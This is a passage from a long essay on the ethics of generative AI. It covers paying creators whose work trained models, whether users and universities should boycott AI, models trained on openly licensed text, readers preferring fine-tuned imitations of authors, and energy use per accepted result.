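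Individual payments might be small. If a 3% charge on €20 billion of annual revenue raised €600 million, and half of that reached three million authors and performers, they would get €100 a year on average. That might be a fair share of a model's revenue, but it would not replace many lost commissions.

Many creators' groups object to losing control. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members represent individual artists and large media businesses, opposed statutory licensing in a November 2026 letter to Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister. Under statutory licensing, the law sets the terms and the owner cannot refuse. The coalition predicted that creators would receive a tiny fraction of their work's value. It also quoted Albanese's own statement that using work without the artist's control, including control of the price, was theft.

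An Australian parliamentary committee has since backed payment for creators. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), the music-rights society APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must also keep control. But Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, distinguishes who gets paid from who gets asked, and thinks the hard question remains open.

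Governments could also help artists without any link to training. *ARTificial* mentions culture funds, taxation and a universal basic income.

| Remedy | Permission | Credit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnright | Yes, but the copyright owner decides | Only if the licence requires it | Yes, to the copyright owner |
| Open Future's fund | Not for publicly available work | No | Yes, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers |
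| Public funding for the arts | No | No | Yes, regardless of whose work the models used |

Credit is the hardest of the three to secure. Some countries give authors a legal right to be named on their work, but that right helps little when nobody can trace an output to its sources.

### An illustrator whose name works as a prompt

Suppose an illustrator posts 400 fantasy paintings online, and a company trains an image generator on them without asking her. Users find that adding her name to a request produces pictures in her style, although none copies a particular painting. Something similar happened to the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski, whose name became popular in requests to Stable Diffusion. Goetze reports that Rutkowski says interest in his commissioned work has fallen, and that Stability AI disabled the use of his name only after he objected publicly.

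The illustrator's objection that she should have been asked applies more to the use of her paintings than to the imitation of her style. Copyright does not protect style, and artists have always imitated one another, so she could not fairly forbid another painter to work in her style. But she posted the paintings for people to enjoy and learn from, and never agreed to let a company use them to build a machine that imitates her on demand. If the company blocks her name, imitating her becomes harder, but the company has still used her 400 paintings.

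Crediting the illustrator is unusually easy here, because the user has typed her name, but she may not want it attached to the output at all. Viewers could mistake the pictures for hers, which would be serious if somebody used the generator to make propaganda. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen had to reassure angry readers after trolls edited racist messages into her comics, and she later learned that image generators could imitate aspects of her style.

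How much the company should pay her depends on how it measures her contribution. If it divided $100 million equally among 5.85 billion pictures, the number in LAION-5B, she would receive about $7 for her 400 paintings. If it paid her one cent for each image that users requested by typing her name, and they requested 500,000, she would receive $5,000. Paying per request better reflects her loss, since those users wanted her style. But it would give nothing to illustrators whose paintings also improved the model but whose names don't appear in users' requests.

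## If the objections hold, should people and institutions stop using the tools?

Even if AI companies wronged authors by training models on their work, and the companies' data centres do serious harm, a student who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem is not necessarily doing anything wrong. The companies chose the training data and built the data centres, and they may carry on whether or not the student uses the chatbot. An argument for giving up the tools therefore needs a further premise that connects the user with the harm.

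Karl de Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, asks whether ethical objections to generative AI would oblige a single university to ban or heavily restrict its students' use of it. He divides the possible premises into two groups. In the first, the claim is that using the tools makes a difference, for example by adding to emissions. In the second, it is that taking part in a harmful practice is wrong even if the harm would be just as great without you. He concludes that neither would oblige a university to act in this way. His examples are energy, low-paid data workers and privacy, but he thinks the same reasoning applies to the collection of training data.

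### Small contributions

De Fine Licht argues that companies build general-purpose models for everyone, so a ban at one university would not prevent a training run. He considers the university's contribution to climate change "effectively zero".

The contribution is small, but it can be estimated. If 30,000 students each sent a hundred median Gemini prompts a day, they would use about 260 MWh a year, about as much as 25 American households use. If 300 of them also used coding agents as heavily as Zeke Hausfather did, that would add about 330 MWh. A university that wanted to save energy would do better to limit coding agents than to ban chatbots.

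De Fine Licht also cites an estimate that AI emits 130 to 2,900 times less carbon than a person doing the same writing or illustration. This is weak support for his case because someone who hands a page of writing to a chatbot still eats, travels and heats a home. The switch reduces emissions only if it leads people to do less of something else that emits carbon.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it a mistake to ignore contributions because they are tiny. In one of his examples, many torturers each add an imperceptible amount to a victim's pain, and together they cause agony. De Fine Licht replies that a single university would still not significantly affect the climate. But each torturer could also say that he does not significantly affect the victim's pain, so this reply does not explain why the university's case is different.

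### A one-in-a-million chance

Using a model can have a tiny but nearly certain effect, because each prompt uses a little electricity. It can also have a large but very unlikely one, if a subscription persuades the company to build more data centres. The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that either a tiny effect or a tiny chance of a large one gives an individual much reason to act, as the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains.

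The usual reply is to multiply the size of the effect by its probability. Suppose that every millionth subscriber triggers a one-megawatt expansion. A new subscriber who does not know the current total has a one-in-a-million chance of being the one who triggers it:

Expected effect = 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 watts = 1 watt

A million subscribers together cause one megawatt of expansion, an average of one watt each. One watt drawn all year is 8.8 kWh, about as much electricity as a hundred median Gemini prompts a day would use over the same year.

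Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have made this argument about eating meat. Norcross imagines that each American chicken eater eats 25 chickens a year, and that farmers cut production only when 10,000 people stop. Each new vegetarian then has a one-in-10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 chickens a year, so the expected number spared is 25 a year.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that buyers often know too much about the supply chain to assume these odds. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. An extra sale could trigger 5,000 more shirts, but the chance that it will be sale number 18,001 is far below one in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.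 Budolfson thinks that unsold stock and waste similarly buffer farms from shoppers' choices. *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* (2016) also concludes that a food purchase probably makes no direct difference, though it allows that there may be less direct reasons to be vegetarian.

Budolfson extends his argument to electricity, claiming that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much power plants generate. This is hard to accept, because generators must supply the energy a lamp uses, and automatic controls adjust their output as demand changes. His argument therefore has little force against the claim that answering a prompt increases electricity generation. It has more force against the claim that a subscriber causes companies to build new data centres, because managers add that capacity in large steps.

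Even there, AI companies differ from Richard because his sales are steady and theirs have been growing fast. If 100,000 people subscribe every day, and the company adds a megawatt every ten days to serve them, one extra subscriber brings each expansion forward by 0.86 seconds. A megawatt used for 0.86 seconds is 0.24 kWh, so 36.5 expansions a year add up to 8.8 kWh, or one watt on average. Spare capacity would delay the expansions without changing this result.

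The calculation assumes that the company builds capacity in proportion to its number of customers. In practice it also builds according to forecasts, and shortages of chips and transformers limit what it can build. During a shortage, an extra subscriber may only slow the service for everyone else. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) provides evidence for both views. Anthropic bought a lot of expensive short-term computing capacity that quarter, which suggests that it adjusts quickly to demand. But it has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and losing one customer will not release it from those contracts. The expected effect of a subscription is probably well above zero, but outsiders cannot say how close it is to the average.

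Budolfson's objection also has an odd consequence, which he points out himself. Farmers could make each purchase harmless by deliberately wasting more meat, even though this would cause more suffering. Similarly, an AI company could make each subscription harmless by building far more data centres than it needed.

Another blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to overcome the buffers. If no realistic number could, the group has no more reason to refuse than the individual. Anyone who uses Budolfson's argument to excuse their own subscription should also doubt that an organised boycott would work.

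### Taking part

Some philosophers hold that people can share responsibility for a harm without making it worse. De Fine Licht discusses Christopher Kutz's complicity principle, under which people are accountable for what they take part in, and a test derived from Immanuel Kant, in which we imagine everyone acting on the same excuse. If every university used AI on the grounds that one university makes no difference, nobody would address the harm.

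De Fine Licht first replies that the harms are not essential to the technology. AI companies could pay their data workers properly and use clean power, and a university can press them to do so while it uses their models. Every university could, without contradiction, adopt a policy of using the tools while working for reform. This works only if the university applies that pressure, and de Fine Licht accepts that many are likely to fall short.

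His second reply is that the principle would rule out too much. The minerals in computers and servers often come from mines that exploit workers and damage the environment. A university that refused to take part in any such harm would have to give up its computers, and could then do little teaching or research. He takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the principle.

But a more moderate rule, against taking part in serious harm when it is easy to avoid, would allow computers and might still forbid chatbots. No modern university could function without computers, while every university managed without chatbots until late 2022. Whether the rule forbids chatbots would then depend on what students lose. De Fine Licht argues that a ban could leave them at a disadvantage to students elsewhere, so that a university might face a dilemma, with strong moral reasons on both sides.

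Budolfson thinks buffers also weaken the charge of complicity. If a shopper's purchase never affects a farm's revenue, the shopper has not supported the farm. This excuse is less convincing for AI subscriptions, because the customer pays the company directly, without a wholesaler or supermarket in between. Someone who pays OpenAI $20 a month increases its revenue by that amount, even if the payment has no effect on its next data centre.

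### Bowman's duty not to empower the industry

In his March 2026 essay, William Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, rejects the usual arguments for a complete ban on using generative models, but thinks that everyone has a duty to deny power to the AI industry.

Bowman begins with the principle that people must not cause harm, however small the harm or great the benefit. He holds them responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee. His principles don't determine which option to choose when every available one causes harm.

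He then considers the standard objections:

- Using electricity is not harmful in itself, and the emissions depend on where it comes from. He considers the effect of one person's use too uncertain to create a duty.
- Copyright infringement may be illegal without being unethical, and he thinks that copyright itself does considerable harm.
- Poor output is a technical failing, and the person who submits bad work is responsible for it.

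The first of these replies fits badly with his own principles. If even the smallest harm counts, he cannot dismiss emissions for being small, and a data centre on an ordinary grid will foreseeably cause some. His principles seem to count against most prompts, as well as most car journeys. His reply on copyright does not answer people who reject copyright but still think it unfair to train on authors' work without asking.

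Bowman thinks these objections make more sense as complaints about power. Electricity does no harm by itself, but a company may be powerful enough to take scarce water from other people or run polluting generators. He applies the same reasoning to employers who force staff to use AI and to companies that replace skilled workers with it.

He does not conclude that people must stop using the models. In his view, people give the industry power when they uncritically repeat its claims or help spread its products, but not when they merely use a model or even pay for one. He argues that investors and lenders support the industry, that most subscriptions seem to lose money, and that the industry would be just as powerful if everyone on earth boycotted it.

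### Who pays for the industry?

Anthropic's accounts contradict this premise for at least one leading company. Nolan reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion and its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, so customers paid for about 97% of those expenses. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. If all its customers left and it kept spending at the third-quarter rate, that money would last less than two years. It would spend less if nobody used its models, but it would also struggle to raise more. Its commitments of $895 billion equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and investors are unlikely to pay for them unless they expect customers to keep coming.

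Bowman's premise was more plausible when he wrote. Nolan's growth figures imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, less than a third of what it was six months later. Bowman's premise may still hold for some of Anthropic's rivals. The programmer Simon Willison relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by the summer, but revenue alone does not show whether customers cover OpenAI's costs.

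He is closer to the truth about individual subscribers. Businesses and other organisations supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000. A customer that spends $100,000 a year pays as much as about 400 people with $20-a-month subscriptions. If it is wrong to fund the industry, large customers bear much more responsibility than individuals.

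People can also support AI companies without paying them. *Why I don't use generative AI*, a reply to Bowman, argues that every use shows a company that people want its product, much as clicks show advertisers that their adverts work. The company can then use its usage figures to persuade other firms to build AI into their software. In an addendum to his essay, Bowman calls a similar argument about usage data "pretty compelling" and suspects it is related to his own instinct to boycott the companies.

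The reply also raises a problem for people who disclose their use of AI. Disclosure is honest, but it shows colleagues that someone they respect finds the tools useful. The user cannot fully explain their ethical views with every disclosure, so a colleague may end up paying $200 a month for a service the user disapproves of.

### Benefiting from a past wrong and funding the next one

Someone who thinks it was wrong to train on authors' work without consent can object to using the models because the user benefits from what the company that trained them did, and may help it do the same again.

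Suppose a company built a bridge with forced labour. Someone who crosses it free of charge benefits from the wrong but does not add to it. Someone who pays a toll while the company uses forced labour on a second bridge helps to fund another wrong. Paying the toll would be much easier to defend if the company had compensated the workers and now paid everyone properly.

Developers regularly train new models, and subscriptions to commercial models help cover the cost. The copyright objection to subscribing is therefore stronger when a company still takes material without permission than when it has begun to license it. A past settlement, such as Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment over pirated books, matters less than the company's current practice.

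Merely benefiting is harder to condemn. If the developer gets no money or encouragement, a user's refusal does nothing for the authors. The user may still owe them something, such as credit where a source can be identified, or support for a scheme to pay them. Buying their books would help them more than refusing to use a finished model. Some people will still refuse because they do not want to benefit from somebody else's mistreatment, whether or not they think refusing helps anyone.

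### Free, downloaded and licensed models

These distinctions help to show when it matters that a model is free or runs on the user's own computer.

| Way of using a model | Money for the developer | Evidence of demand | Benefit from unlicensed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid subscription | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free account | Not from the user | Yes | Yes |
| Account paid for by a university or employer | Yes, from the institution | Yes | Yes |
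| Downloaded model on the user's computer | No | Little beyond the download count | Yes |
| Downloaded model trained with permission | No | Little beyond the download count | No |

Paying for a model may help to fund the next one, so the objections can still apply even though its training is finished. Someone who downloads an old model and keeps using it avoids most of this problem.

Bowman uses some commercial models he can access for free as a faculty member, and considers the expense to the industry a small bonus. But part of that expense is electricity, so someone who objects on environmental grounds should not welcome it. Free users also add to the usage figures that a company can show to investors.

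Bowman has no qualms about running models on his own computer. De Fine Licht adds that tools built on downloadable models such as Llama are further removed from the original wrongdoing, which reduces the user's share of the blame under some theories of complicity. That distance reduces the user's support for the developer, but it makes less difference to whether the user benefits, because a tool built on Llama still relies on its training on the authors' books.

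Using a downloaded model can still harm other people. *AI’s chicken sandwich problem* contrasts using AI to tidy up a photograph with using it to make a book cover in place of an artist. The artist loses the same commission whether the model runs in a data centre or on a laptop. The essay calls it reasonable to judge each use separately, but expresses doubt that this is enough, given how companies promote and package the tools.

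A model trained with permission would meet the consent objection most directly. *Are LLMs inherently unethical?* at first said that such a model would be too limited to justify its cost, but later added that preliminary research suggested otherwise. A developer could apparently respect websites' opt-outs with little loss of performance, except on some specialised subjects. The paper warns that this might change if nearly every site opted out. If models trained with permission turn out to be nearly as good, users will give up little by choosing one and will have less excuse for using the others.

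### Personal boycotts

The best-known consumer campaign against an AI company is QuitGPT, which urges people to delete ChatGPT. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes it as a youth-led movement concerned with OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (Everything-PR, 2026) reports that the campaign claimed 700,000 pledges by June 2026 and that OpenAI's president gave $25 million to a political committee supporting Donald Trump.

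If all 700,000 pledgers had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year, or about 0.4% of $40 billion. The real loss is almost certainly much smaller. A Harvard working paper that analysed card payments by 174 million consumers found that only 2.9% of Americans paid for a major AI service in April 2026 (reported in Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). If the same share of the pledgers had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $5 million a year.

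Companies may not notice a boycott of this size. Lisa reports that the four main providers keep only 20–45% of their subscribers for a year, so more than half already leave for other reasons. People who leave on principle need to say so if they want the company to know why.

The Harvard researchers also found that consumers increasingly see the main chatbots as close substitutes, so a customer who wants to punish OpenAI can easily switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini. But switching does little for someone who objects to training without consent or to the industry's energy use, since the other companies raise similar problems. Resist and Unsubscribe, an allied campaign, repeats QuitGPT's claim that the most effective boycotts have been narrow and easy, but a boycott of the whole industry would be neither.

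A column quoted by Big Medium says that one person's choice won't matter much to the technology companies. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026) replies that a single raindrop does not wear away a mountain either. To those who think it is too late to stop AI, the essay answers that society got rid of leaded petrol and asbestos despite opposition from people who profited from them. Both are good examples of change, but governments ended most of their use by law, so they don't show that boycotts work. The essay's author does not expect people to stop using AI.

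A boycott can also work by starting conversations. Bowman has spent only about $10 on AI, for experiments, and expects his refusal to have more effect through the conversations it starts than through the money it denies the companies. By that reasoning, a teacher or a well-known programmer who would refuse publicly has more reason to boycott than someone who would quietly cancel a subscription.

### Bans by institutions

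An institution can affect far more AI use than an individual can, but a ban does not always reduce that use. De Fine Licht cites evidence that people use AI covertly when an employer or university forbids it. He worries most about students with little money or time, who may be the most likely to use it covertly and the least able to afford tools with good privacy protection. If students simply move from a university account to a free one, the ban saves no electricity or water.

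A ban is easier to justify when an institution wants to control its own work. Gentoo can refuse AI-assisted contributions even if doing so has no effect on the AI industry. Bowman has tried to restrict the use of generative models at his university, but does not forbid them in his own lab, where he holds users responsible for every line they submit.

De Fine Licht would prefer universities to use their position as customers to influence AI companies. These companies want universities' contracts and graduates, so a group of universities might persuade one to improve its treatment of data workers or its energy use. He also suggests choosing efficient providers and paying to offset emissions. Offsets address only the environmental objection, and only if the projects they fund prevent emissions that would otherwise have occurred.

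Famous universities may have greater responsibilities, because others are more likely to copy Harvard than to copy a little-known college. If Harvard can make AI use seem normal by allowing it, then setting limits would presumably encourage restraint.

### Laws and disclosure

Some critics think that refusing to use the tools is the wrong remedy for harmful production. *Are LLMs inherently unethical?* compares AI to shoes, bananas and computers, which companies often produce in exploitative ways. People usually respond by demanding regulation or taking collective action, and few conclude that nobody should wear shoes. The comparison is fair, although many people who want better laws also avoid the worst manufacturers in the meantime.

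A law can achieve much more than a boycott because it covers people who do not care about the issue. AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh in 2025. A rule that cut this by 1% would save as much electricity as 170 million people each giving up a hundred short prompts a day. A right to refuse training or a compulsory payment to authors would also apply to every developer in the country, while a boycott affects only the companies that its supporters already paid.

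An individual's influence on the law is also uncertain. Budolfson points out that one vote has almost no chance of deciding a large election when one candidate has a reliable lead. The odds are better in a small town voting on a data centre, or in a professional association drafting its own policy. Someone who excuses their subscription by saying that one person makes no difference cannot consistently expect one letter to a legislator to make up for it.

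Disclosure is a more modest demand, and would help people make the other choices well. A university cannot choose the most efficient coding agent if no company publishes its agent's energy use, and an author cannot easily object to training if nobody knows which books a developer used. A large customer can ask for this information in its contract without waiting for a new law. It will have more bargaining power before it builds its courses or software around one company's model.

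People can use the tools and still campaign for better rules, as Bowman does, and users who understand the technology may make better-informed critics. But Times Higher Education's *AI is here to stay* rightly warns against treating widespread use as a reason to join in. People who plan to use a model until the law improves should be able to say what they are doing to improve it, and what a company would have to do for them to stop.

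## Do the objections really stand apart from output quality?

The clean-inputs test supposes that every author has licensed their work, and the flawless-output test supposes that the models make no mistakes. Researchers have now come fairly close to both conditions. Some have trained language models only on openly licensed text, and others have produced imitations of living novelists that many readers prefer to the work of trained writers. Their results suggest that the complaint about permission is independent of quality, but the complaints about lost income and wasted energy depend on it.

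### Models trained on openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a good language model requires unlicensed text. They gathered 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, Wikipedia, open-source code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. They therefore excluded the many works whose licences forbid commercial use.

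People often repost other people's work under a licence they have no right to grant, so the researchers left out several popular collections whose licence labels they did not trust. For web pages, they looked for a Creative Commons notice, then checked the 1,000 sites that supplied the most text by hand. After they removed duplicates and poor-quality material, 1.8 terabytes remained, or roughly 460 billion tokens.

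They used this text to train two versions of a model called Comma, each with 7 billion weights. One trained on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, so both trained on much of the text several times. The table compares them with models trained on unlicensed text. The average covers 11 benchmarks.

| Model | Training tokens | Average | General knowledge (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) |
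|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

With the same amount of training, Comma does about as well as its rivals. It is better than the Llama models at programming and general knowledge, and worse at guessing how an everyday scene continues. Success at this last task depends heavily on tutorials, personal blogs and text about hobbies and sports, which people seldom release under open licences.

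In a smaller experiment, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on their openly licensed collection averaged 40.8, against 43.7 for one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages. Models trained on earlier openly licensed collections scored between 36.2 and 37.6.

When the amount of text is equal, a model trained only on openly licensed text scores about three points lower. The bigger handicap is that there is so little openly licensed text. Qwen3 trained on nearly 80 times as many tokens as the filtered Common Pile contains. Llama 1 and Llama 2 date from 2023, so a model that matches them is far behind the ones people use now.

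Several successors have appeared. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained on the Common Pile, which beat other openly licensed models of its size but not those trained on riskier data. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) collects 154.6 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. *MixtureVitae* (2025) reports that a model trained on its mostly permissively licensed collection matched or beat SmolLM2 at mathematics and programming, although SmolLM2 was trained with much more computation and unlicensed data.

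Part of the *MixtureVitae* collection is synthetic text, written by other models. Kandpal and colleagues had excluded synthetic text because it is unsettled whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. An author who objects to that training could reasonably see the synthetic text as an indirect use of their work.

The Dutch model GPT-NL shows what can happen under a stricter rule. Its developers, a group of public research bodies, use only text they have positive permission to use, including the archives of most major Dutch news publishers. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) compares it with Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers use the open web but remove pages whose owners have opted out. Apertus scored higher than GPT-NL on all four Dutch benchmarks, although it is smaller and was not designed for Dutch. GPT-NL scored barely above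 random guessing on factual knowledge.

In his analysis, Paul Keller concludes that a developer who refuses data the law allows cannot build a competitive model. His evidence is too weak to establish this because, as he acknowledges, the two models differ in other ways and GPT-NL was scored before its final stage of training. GPT-NL's developers also left out Wikipedia, whose licence explicitly allows reuse, because they feared the licence might oblige them to release the model. Comma's developers used Wikipedia heavily. Excess caution may therefore explain some of GPT-NL's weakness, and the shortage of Dutch text may explain some too. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes what its creators call the biggest permissively licensed Dutch collection, which adds only 36 billion tokens of new Dutch text.

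### What certification covers

A buyer who wants a model trained with permission can look for a certificate. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be provided for training under a contract with someone entitled to license it, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. Any model that generated synthetic training data must meet the same rule. The developer must also check where the data came from and keep records, and Fairly Trained reviews the certificate every year.

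Even Comma might not pass. Its training data includes books published in the United States before 1929, which are in the public domain there. But most European countries will protect a 1928 novel until the end of 2030 if its author died in 1960.

The certificate also requires less than the clean-inputs test, in which every author agrees to a fee they are happy with. Fairly Trained counts a licence from a record label or a stock image library as consent, so a musician may have had no say in the deal. GPT-NL has a similar problem. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports the project's claim to be the first with paid agreements covering all the major publishers in one country. But according to Open Future, the publishers receive nothing in advance and share half of the net licence revenue, and a Dutch authors' association has said it is unclear whether the journalists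 will get any of it.

Open licences raise a different difficulty, because someone who released code under one in 2012 allowed almost any reuse but could hardly have had language models in mind. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that most open licences cover formats "whether now known or hereafter devised". That is a good legal answer, but it may not satisfy the programmer, who usually cannot withdraw the licence. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), an interview study, found that creative workers wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, and that their decisions about consent could change as the technology advanced.

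Comma does not solve the problem of credit either. Most of these licences require attribution, and Kandpal and colleagues say that tracing a model's output to its sources is still a research problem.

None of Fairly Trained's criteria concern electricity, water or competition with artists. Training Comma took about as much computation as training an unlicensed model of the same size on the same number of tokens. People who keep objecting to a certified model may have had these other complaints from the start, so they have not necessarily changed their reasons for objecting.

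### When readers prefer the imitation

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) changed the quality of the output. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang, and paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in those authors' styles. They gave the same instructions to three chatbot models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with 20 sample passages and a description of each author's style.

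The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on each author's books. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. They left out the passages they had based the writing tasks on, and checked that the models did not simply copy from the books.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Readers chose the passage they thought was better written or, in a separate task, closer to the author's style.

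The researchers report the results as odds ratios, which make readers' preferences look stronger than percentages do. If readers choose the model's passage 80% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 4 and the odds of choosing the human passage are one quarter, so the odds ratio is 16. The table converts the ratios into the chance that a reader chose the model's passage.

| Readers | Question | Model with instructions only | Model fine-tuned on the author's books |
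|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference and made the models' passages much harder to detect. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the passages from the ordinary models and 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not include the work of turning raw text into a publishable book.

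A 450-word passage is much shorter than a novel, and the human writers were imitating someone else's style, which most of them would not choose to do. The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. But the models date from 2024, so current ones can probably do better from instructions alone.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their results support the market dilution theory by showing that a model can produce cheap and attractive substitutes for an author's work. They conclude that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use. They think the makers of general-purpose models have a stronger case, especially if they block requests for imitations.

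Better output strengthens one part of the consent objection, the complaint about lost income. Suppose a company trains a model on a novelist's books without asking her, and the model writes so badly that nobody reads the results. She can still complain that the company should have asked, but she has lost no sales. If readers come to prefer the model's novels to hers, she can also complain that she has lost income.

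If a copyright holder asks for a share of the profits, the amount a company owes her may also depend on the quality of the model's output. The Dutch publishers' half of GPT-NL's revenue, for example, will be worth little if nobody wants to use the model. But quality doesn't affect whether a company needed the copyright holder's permission.

Licensing does not remove the problem of competition, because competition also affects people who never signed a license. A novelist could sell a developer the right to imitate her and be pleased with the fee. Other novelists in her genre might still lose readers to the imitations, even if the developer never used their books.

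### Energy per accepted result

Quality enters the environmental account through failed attempts. A user who rejects an answer and asks again uses more electricity, so the energy needed to get something usable depends on how often the model succeeds:

Energy per accepted result = energy per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose one model uses 2 Wh per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time. It needs four attempts on average, so each accepted result takes 8 Wh. Another model uses 5 Wh per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so each accepted result takes 5.6 Wh. The second model uses two and a half times as much energy per attempt but about 30% less per accepted result. The first model would have to succeed 36% of the time to match it.

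The formula assumes that failed attempts use as much energy as successful ones, that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, and that the user keeps trying until one does. If a task is beyond the model, trying again only uses more electricity. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026), a study of compressed models, divides the energy used in all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of completed tasks. It gives no figure for a model that never completes a task, since that would mean dividing by zero.

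*Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) measured the extra energy AI agents use when they are forced to fail. On reasoning tasks, one forced failure raised the energy needed to reach the goal to 1.62–2.03 times the normal amount, and two raised it to 2.64–2.94 times. Energy per call to the model changed by less than 15%. A company that reported only its energy per prompt could therefore make an unreliable agent look as efficient as a reliable one.

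How an agent recovers from failure also affects its energy use. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that restarted a task after a failure with agents that resumed it. As the title indicates, repeating some of the work can use less energy overall when unfinished tasks are counted.

More accurate models do not always use less energy per correct answer. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested downloadable models on questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Among the 29 set-ups that got at least 80% right, energy use per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh. Some of this gap comes from the hardware, because the set-up that used the least energy ran on a single graphics card and the one that used the most ran on eight larger chips.

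On the study's other benchmarks, models that reasoned at length before answering were more accurate than those that did not, but they typically used 1.7 to 4.5 times as much energy per correct answer. The extra energy may still be worthwhile on a problem that the quicker models cannot solve at all.

A user may also accept a bad result without noticing. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who write programs for their research. The best single predictor of how productive the tools made them feel was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. The researchers could not tell whether the code was correct. If some of it was wrong, the energy per accepted result would look low, and the mistakes would later need repair or lead to a faulty paper.

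Better output can reduce the energy needed for each result, but people may respond by asking for more results (a rebound effect).

### When is electricity wasted?

Critics who call generative AI wasteful may mean that it uses more electricity than the job requires, which engineers can settle by measurement. If a 1.5 Wh set-up answers a question as well as a 50 Wh one, the extra 48.5 Wh is wasted, whatever anyone thinks of the question.

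But the critics often mean that the job was not worth doing. Suppose a model produces 100 drafts of an advertisement at 2 Wh each, using 200 Wh in total. If an editor accepts 50 of them, the energy used per accepted draft is 4 Wh. If a stricter editor accepts only five, it is 40 Wh, although the total is the same. Someone who thinks the world needs no more advertisements would accept none and consider all 200 Wh wasted.

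People judge other uses of energy the same way. A heated swimming pool is a waste to someone who never swims, and its owner may think the same of a neighbour's Christmas lights. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about what is wasteful. This is not irrational, but it means that someone with a low opinion of generative AI's output will tend to find the environmental objection more convincing.

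A kilowatt-hour from a gas plant causes the same warming whether it powers a cancer study or a spam campaign. Better output would therefore not weaken Holger Levsen's climate objection in the Debian vote, but it would weaken Molly White's, which weighs the drawbacks against the benefits.

### The reasons people give

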